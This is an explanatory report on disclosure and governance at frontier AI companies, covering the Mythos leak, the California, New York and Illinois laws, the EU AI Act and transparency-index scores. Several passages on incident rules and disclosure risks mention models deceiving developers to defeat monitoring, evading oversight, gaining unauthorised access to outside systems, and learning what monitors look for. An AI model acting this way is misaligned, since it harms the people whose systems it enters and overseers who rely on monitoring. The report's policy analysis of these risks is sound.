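# Transparency and open governance in companies that build powerful technology

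## What do transparency and open governance mean for a technology company?

Transparency, in a company, means letting people outside it see what it does, knows and decides. Open governance means giving people outside its management both that view and some power over the decisions. Both ideas began outside computing. Investors have long had a right to audited accounts, and regulators of medicines and nuclear plants see test results that most of the public never reads. Both ideas now matter a good deal for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also test them for dangerous abilities, so they learn of the dangers first.

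The word "open" causes much of the confusion. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) examines 98 concepts of openness from different disciplines and traces the word's usual meaning in AI to open-source software, where anyone may read, change and reuse the code. So when a company calls itself open, people tend to think of a product they can download. This is open release, which is separate from both transparency and open governance.

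### Seeing, influencing and taking

An AI model is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Open release means publishing the weights for anyone to run and alter, and a company that has published them cannot take them back. Meta lost control of its LLaMA language model without intending a general release. It had offered the weights case by case to academic researchers and others, but someone leaked them a week later, and the file is now available to everyone on a file-sharing network (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*).

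Companies can also choose something between full release and total secrecy, such as giving access only to vetted users or letting people use the technology through the company's own servers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a recent example, in which since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to the advanced cyber abilities of Anthropic's models.

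A company can offer transparency, open governance or open release without the other two. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview without openly releasing the model itself. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it was not making available commercially.

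For-profit companies develop most large models, including downloadable ones, and keep control of their development, according to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). A programmer who downloads the weights can study and change her copy, but she has no vote on what the company trains next and may not learn how it made the model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that people often conflate openness with transparency. The two do tend to go together. Companies that released their weights scored higher on average in a 2024 index of disclosure, especially on how they build their models.

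A company can have open governance without releasing its models for download or publishing documents. A trust with the right to choose directors, for example, might see every internal safety assessment without any of them being made public. Open governance may even lead to a more closed product. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI" (wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and wider influence over decisions) and note that they can conflict. If the public had a say and preferred to restrict a dangerous model, fewer people would be able to use it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that, of the four, open-sourcing contributes least to wider influence over decisions.

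### Four questions about any disclosure

For each disclosure a company makes, it helps to ask what the company reveals, to whom, when, and whether anyone can check it. Whether the company is transparent overall is too broad a question to answer.

A company may disclose a model's capabilities, the results of safety tests, an incident, its finances, or the control rights that determine who can dismiss its directors. It may also disclose its internal deployment, meaning its use of a model for its own work, which may begin before the public knows the model exists. Several earlier papers apply this term only to systems that the developer alone can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models,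 even if customers can buy it too. A reporting rule based on the narrower definition would stop applying on the day the model went on sale, even though the model might still be helping to build its successor.

Companies guard their algorithmic secrets most closely. These are undisclosed methods for training better models or training models more cheaply. A rival who learns such a method can build new models, whereas someone who steals weights gets only one finished model. Methods can also leave with an employee who remembers them. "Trade secret" is a broader legal term. In US law, it roughly means information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It can cover algorithmic secrets and weights as well as prices or customer lists.

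California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish if they describe and justify each redaction. The act's list of definitions does not include "trade secret", but it does define the companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

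A company may disclose information to the public, a regulator, an auditor, investors, rivals or its own staff, and a document that serves one may be useless to another. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. The researchers recruited partly through their own acquaintances, and the figures measure satisfaction, so they cannot show which group is better informed. They are consistent with the complaint that technical people write these documents for other technical people.

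The usefulness of a disclosure depends partly on when a company makes it. Disclosure before a decision gives the recipient a chance to change that decision. Disclosure when a product is released helps customers choose and take precautions. Disclosure after an incident can help other companies avoid the same failure, but it comes too late for anyone the incident harmed.

Transparency depends partly on whether outsiders can check what a company reports. Charnock and colleagues concede that an outsider can hardly confirm a report about a company's internal models without access to them, and that the company could understate the risks. Even a long and detailed report may therefore rest entirely on the company's word.

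### One dangerous fact, many audiences

In early 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that it had found to be much better than any other at breaking into computers. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store. One was a draft announcement of the model, Claude Mythos, which described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

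Outsiders learned much the same thing about a new Anthropic model by four routes. Anthropic announced a limited release on 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had already discussed the model with US officials. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received the model for defensive work, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access.

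| Route | What they learned | To whom | When | Could they check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft | The company's claim | Everyone | Before the company intended | No |
| Talks with officials | Offensive and defensive cyber abilities | US government | Before the limited release | Only with the model or the test records |
| Model card | Test methods and results | Everyone | At the limited release | In part: most readers could not rerun the tests |
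| Early access | The model itself | Selected defenders | From the limited release | Yes, by running it on their own software |

Defenders have the most to gain from access to Mythos Preview. A firm that maintains an operating system can use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own code, and Anthropic claims the model had already identified thousands that were previously unknown. But each added recipient is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the capability. Everyone without access has to wait, which the software developer Simon Willison called "the bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners". Anthropic defends the wait in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, saying that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access.

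Officials can pass on a warning or press for delay. On 7 April the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called together the heads of the largest banks to make sure they were taking precautions. Three days later Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release until officials had "figured everything out". It is hard to tell whether the officials changed anything, because the leaked draft had already set out a cautious rollout that began with a small group. They certainly knew about the decision, but this was open governance only if they also had some power over it. Telling a government is also risky, because it may want the capability for itself or be in dispute with the company. At the time, Anthropic was challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

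An outside evaluator could test the claim only by handling the dangerous model. Staff who know could object or go to a regulator, but a leak becomes more likely as more of them know. Rivals learn that the ability is achievable, but not how to achieve it. Careful rivals might respond by strengthening their safeguards, though hasty ones might speed up development instead.

Investors sold shares in security companies within a day of the leak, acting on an unverified draft. On 27 March, CrowdStrike fell 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3% (ShareCompare, 2026). Barchart's *CrowdStrike, Zscaler, and SentinelOne Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* attributes the drop to fear that such a model would reduce demand for security services, but notes that the whole market fell that day, so the leak cannot account for all of it. Eleven days later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among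 Anthropic's launch partners.

Attackers can read anything a company publishes. A general claim about a risk gives them little beyond a hint about whose model weights are worth stealing, but a description of an unrepaired flaw would give them a way in. Bommasani and colleagues make roughly this distinction, arguing that companies can publish general facts about a risk but should give the details of a vulnerability first to those able to fix it. Ordinary users can update their software and write to their representatives, but they cannot repair their bank's systems, so their safety depends mostly on how the recipients who can fix such flaws respond.

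### The case for openness and the case against

The simplest argument for openness is that the company holds the information, other people bear part of the risk, and nobody can rely on promises they cannot check. Bommasani and colleagues cite the energy industry as a warning, because its companies did not fully share with policymakers what they understood about their products' effects on the climate. Openness also rewards good conduct. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that a reputation for care can restrain a company only if others can see how it behaves. Outsiders may also notice problems that insiders have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

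However, secrecy helps companies fund their work. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company has less reason to spend the money if rivals can copy the result for free. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a firm suffers when rivals use information it discloses. A cautious developer that disclosed its methods might also lose its lead to a reckless one.

Publishing some facts also helps attackers. An intruder or a misbehaving model can learn what to avoid from a description of what a monitoring system looks for. *The Role of Cooperation* favours openness but accepts that developers should hold back private data and systems that are easy to misuse.

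The prospect of publication can distort what employees write down. An engineer who expects to see her risk memo in a newspaper may soften it, or report the risk by phone instead. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, because they would then have to report what they found. They do not measure this effect. If it is large, compulsory publication could leave companies knowing less about their own risks.

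They propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive details. This partly addresses the worries about rivals and attackers, provided the recipients can keep the details secret. It does less to encourage candour, since a regulator can act on what a company admits in a memo. The public must also now trust the recipients instead of the company. Bommasani and colleagues are more hopeful. They believe the industry's practices are still so immature that companies could disclose much more with little or no downside, starting with facts their competitors already know. That is plausible for routine test results but harder to apply to a discovery like Mythos, which was new to competitors too.

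## What must AI companies disclose by law?

In the United States, the duty to disclose the dangers of frontier AI comes mainly from laws in three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template, to which Illinois has added a compulsory outside audit. The European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act, which covers more models and relies more on officials reading documents in private.

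The state laws deal only with catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring decisions and bad medical advice fall outside the definition, however many people they affect.

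Summaries of these laws sometimes give different thresholds. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) lists a threshold of 100 people and a minimum training cost of $100 million for New York. The amended New York act contains neither figure and uses the same numbers as California.

### One model, from training to accident

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a large model in California. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past the computing threshold, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Any later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total.

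The company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using the model internally, including the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

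The company might then use the model in its own research for six months before anyone outside hears of it. During that time it doesn't have to tell the public anything about this particular model, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The duty covers internal use of the company's frontier models in general, so it seems to continue after a model goes on sale, avoiding the gap that a narrower definition of internal deployment would leave.

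The company must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Readers can learn little about the model's dangers from this information. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A model card that contains all the required information meets the requirement.

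Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, even without selling it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's launch partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, which looks more like use than evaluation. So Anthropic probably had to publish a report on the model, though the act didn't require the full 244 pages it published.

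If something goes wrong, the company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to the weights, changes them or takes them without authority, and this results in death or injury;
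- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This list leaves out a good deal. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the company would owe no report under the first item unless someone was hurt. If a model broke into another company's database on its own initiative, the break-in would count only if the harm was catastrophic in scale or the model had also deceived its developer in the way described. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, and calls on California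 to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. An earlier draft of the bill went further, but legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### How the three states differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table uses that amendment (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), SB 53, and SB 315 (formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

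| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California, from 2028 |
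| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The same | The same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if imminent |
| Reports on internal deployment | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set | Large developers, every three months or on a schedule the state agrees | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, with some state agreement |
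| Audit | None | None | Yearly, by an independent third party |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks | None in the act | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for registration | Attorney General; state emergency agency for registration |

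The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from the day a company "discovers" an incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discovers" among the act's undefined terms, and a company that investigates slowly might argue that it has not discovered anything yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The National Law Review advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. A company with users in all three states will probably work to the 72-hour deadline everywhere, since it would be awkward to report the same incident to California days after reporting it to New York.

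A large developer that already publishes a framework for California can largely reuse it in Illinois, so the later start there also matters less than it seems. The new burden is the audit, which requires the company to let someone else check whether it follows its framework.

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register and disclose certain owners. A privately held company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more. California has no such requirement. This disclosure is the part of the state laws closest to open governance, since officials at least learn who the main owners are. But it gives nobody outside the company a vote, and it doesn't cover special rights to appoint directors, which can matter more than the size of a shareholding.

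New York's regulator can also add to the law's requirements. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which the state has set up within its Department of Financial Services, may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. In California, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to the committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

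Of these acts, only California's and Illinois's protect whistleblowers, and the protection is narrow. It covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the sales team who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the California bill before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

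A protected employee in California may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The list omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the company's own incident reports. Illinois includes its emergency agency, but California gives employees better remedies. If an employee in California shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court may also award her lawyers' fees if she wins. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation without these provisions.

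All three acts impose duties on smaller frontier developers, but their main penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up that trained a model above the threshold before earning much revenue would not face the main fines for ignoring these duties.

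### What reaches the public and what stays with the state

In each state, the public gets the company's safety framework, any material changes to it and the reasons for them, and the company's transparency reports. In Illinois, the public will also get a summary of each year's audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of registered large developers.

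Companies disclose the rest to officials. All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, and the California and Illinois acts also exempt employees' reports. California's Legislature said that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption has no expiry date, although this reasoning is weaker for an incident that ended two years ago than for a flaw that nobody has repaired.

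Officials will publish summaries of these confidential reports, but much later and in less detail. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents beginning on 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All of them must anonymise and aggregate incidents and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. Although only a handful of companies train models of this size, a reader may learn that there were three incidents in a year without learning whether one company had all three.

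The division follows the proposal to give the public a summary and the state the sensitive details, except that for internal deployment the state, too, routinely gets only a summary. California legislators first intended companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models, but the final act lets companies send the state confidential summaries instead.

### Redactions

A company may black out passages even in documents meant for the public. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" the company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. New York and Illinois use almost the same words. The company first decides what to redact without needing anyone's approval.

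A company that redacts a document before publishing it must describe and justify each redaction in the published version and keep the full text for five years. It might explain, for instance, that it removed the name of a monitoring tool because an intruder could use that information. But the company must give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can be vague if a precise description would reveal the secret.

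None of the three acts gives readers, journalists or rivals a procedure for challenging a redaction. The Attorney General could sue on the ground that unnecessary redactions make a document noncompliant. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no private right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty. So the challenge has to come from an official who has probably seen no more than the public has and must first suspect that the redacted passage contains something improper.

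Illinois offers a partial remedy from 2028, because its auditors will see the unredacted versions. It is unclear how much of what they see will reach the state. The Illinois General Assembly gave officials access to the auditor's report "with redactions", but it also exempted any unredacted copy that officials hold from public requests.

Omission may be a bigger problem than redaction. The acts mostly require descriptions and summaries, so a company can leave out details without having to redact them or justify their absence. For example, a statement that testers found "no significant uplift" may leave out more than a page with three words redacted.

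### Companies write the rules they must keep

Under these acts, each large developer sets its own limits on how dangerous a model may be, publishes them and is liable if it breaks them. The acts themselves set no limit, such as a ban on releasing a model that fails a particular test. A state can fine a developer for failing to publish, failing to report, breaching its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A false statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

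Supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the *California Report* of June 2025. A month later, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented his amendments to SB 53 as building on that approach. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Under SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the claims.

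One objection to enforcing companies' own safety promises is that it rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that helps a novice complete more than a third of the steps towards a biological weapon until an outside laboratory has reviewed its safeguards, while another promises only to apply "appropriate mitigations" to models of concern. If both release the same dangerous model in a hurry, the Attorney General has a case against the first company but very little against the second, so a careful lawyer would advise the first to make its promise vaguer.

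SB 53 does little to prevent this. The committee analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's wording is a little stronger because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. An official could use those words against an empty framework. If one of its own rules becomes inconvenient, a company can also rewrite it without any state's approval, though it must publish the change and a justification.

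The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and the largest developers earn far more. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The committee attributes these and other cuts to efforts to meet opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the law as weakened after technology industry lobbying. The publicity from a fine, or what a lawsuit revealed, might still hurt a company, but the sum itself would hardly change a decision about a major release.

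Defenders reply that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write better rules. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect information. Companies have to write down their thresholds, test results and accidents, so a later legislature can see which precautions worked and make them compulsory.

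This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it works only if companies disclose something informative. If the objection is right and frameworks become vaguer over time, they will also be poor evidence for later rules. Singer and colleagues seem aware of this, since they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. They are not neutral observers. Singer also worked on the *California Report*, and members of the study's writing and advisory groups have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. Even so, they openly say that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

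New York has begun to hire people who can verify what AI companies disclose. According to The Paypers, the state has launched a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Companies would be less comfortable publishing vague frameworks if these bodies questioned them. But the bodies may find it hard to hire specialists, because the companies can pay much more.

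CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. Despite the headline, the provisions CBS describes do not require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, as the Illinois law does.

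### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats a general-purpose model as a product entering the European market, so its duties apply to ordinary models as well as frontier ones. Since August 2025, a company placing a new general-purpose model on that market has had to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the authorities on request. The company must also tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content used for training. None of the three state acts above requires such a summary, though a separate California law requires documentation of training data.

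The act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for the developer. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

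The details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company writes a framework much like California's and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. It has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

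Europeans outside government may see less of this than Californians do. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. European officials, however, see more and can do more than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, while California could seek $1 million per violation.

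The two systems partly complement each other. EU officials can read what a company publishes to comply with California law and compare it with the fuller report they hold. A mismatch would be worth investigating in both California and the EU, although the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what EU officials could share.

### What the first year of SB 53 has produced

SB 53 started slowly. Early in 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, and companies had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law because it had been in effect for only a month (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

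By November 2026 there still appeared to be no public figures for incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower complaints, and no widely reported penalty. This is weak evidence about how companies have behaved. The reports are confidential by design and the first official summaries are not due until January 2027, so the lack of figures does not show whether any reports were filed. A penalty would be harder to miss, because the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect one. But the Attorney General may also resolve a problem privately, with a letter or a telephone call.

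The January summaries will give the first real indication. After a year in which models broke into outside systems, a count of zero could mean either that nothing met the statutory definition, which would support the complaint that the definition is too narrow, or that companies failed to report.

The law's clearest effect so far has been on other legislatures. Singer and colleagues credit it with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's amendment in similar terms. Companies also benefited, because one framework can now serve three states.

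### Federal proposals and the fate of state law

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages state regulation of AI in favour of a uniform national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law can override conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption, but this generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation made under one. Illinois went ahead with SB 315 in July 2026 despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration. Wiener told his February audience that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too, and that SB 53 would make a good national standard. In September, Newsom also called for robust national rules.

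Several proposals would create federal disclosure duties, including a Senate bill reported in September 2026, a draft bill from Anthropic, and a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that companies disclose AI's part in AI research. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, which industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed. A company that already publishes a framework has an interest in a law that makes its rivals do the same. There is good reason to check what such a company's draft leaves out, though its interest alone doesn't justify rejecting the draft.

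Disclosing how much of a company's research is done by AI would fill a gap in the state laws. These laws require a company to report its own assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but they don't require it to state what share of its research its models carry out or how fast that share is growing. If a company judged the risk to be low, it might send officials a reassuring paragraph every quarter while handing over most of its research to the models. A figure for the share of work would be easier to compare between companies, provided they measured it in the same way.

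A federal law would not have to displace the state acts, which already let companies meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A company can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and any breach of that rule becomes a breach of California's act. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, so a federal law limited to disclosure would not qualify there.

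Congress could instead pre-empt the state acts, and SB 53 would not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. The effect on disclosure would depend on what replaced them. The public could learn more under a federal act with the same duties and a better-staffed regulator. If Congress pre-empted the state acts without creating duties of its own, companies could stop publishing frameworks and reporting incidents to the states, and there might be no official summaries after the first ones.

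## How much do AI companies disclose in practice?

OpenAI's founders said in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In 2019 the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for about nine months, citing possible misuse. A year later it still published the size of GPT-3 and the mix of text used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), by contrast, covers the model's exam results and safety tests but omits its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding them. Most of its large rivals now withhold much the same information.

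### How the Transparency Index works

The most detailed measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of mostly university researchers has compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the base for many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage policies to whistleblower protection. Each question has a written standard, and a company earns one point if its disclosure meets it.

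The researchers asked 23 companies to each fill in a report on their main model, and seven did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six important companies that had not sent one, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people then scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then see its provisional score and dispute it, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

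| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

These scores partly measure how much effort a company put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because a company can publish new information while preparing its report. Anthropic commented on the researchers' draft but did not write its own report, so its score of 46 may be lower than if it had written one.

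Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing and other inputs, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three. But IBM also risked less by disclosing. It put the cost of a model in its Granite 3 family at about $10 million, which is very little by frontier standards, and it sells to businesses that want to know what a model contains before they build on it. Developers disclose least about computing for the models that probably took the most computing power to train. IBM's example shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but a frontier developer might lose more by doing so.

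Five of the companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five ranked in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing result but gain little from an excellent one.

### Have companies become more secretive?

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of this movement comes from changes in the index itself.

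Stanford's 2023 transparency index used only what companies had already published. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to send reports, and on average each company made new information public on about 17 indicators. So the index itself caused a good part of the rise in disclosure that it measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

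The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 with an average score of about 22, and several of the previous year's companies dropped out. The average score of the nine companies included in both years fell by only about six points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Among these nine, IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37.

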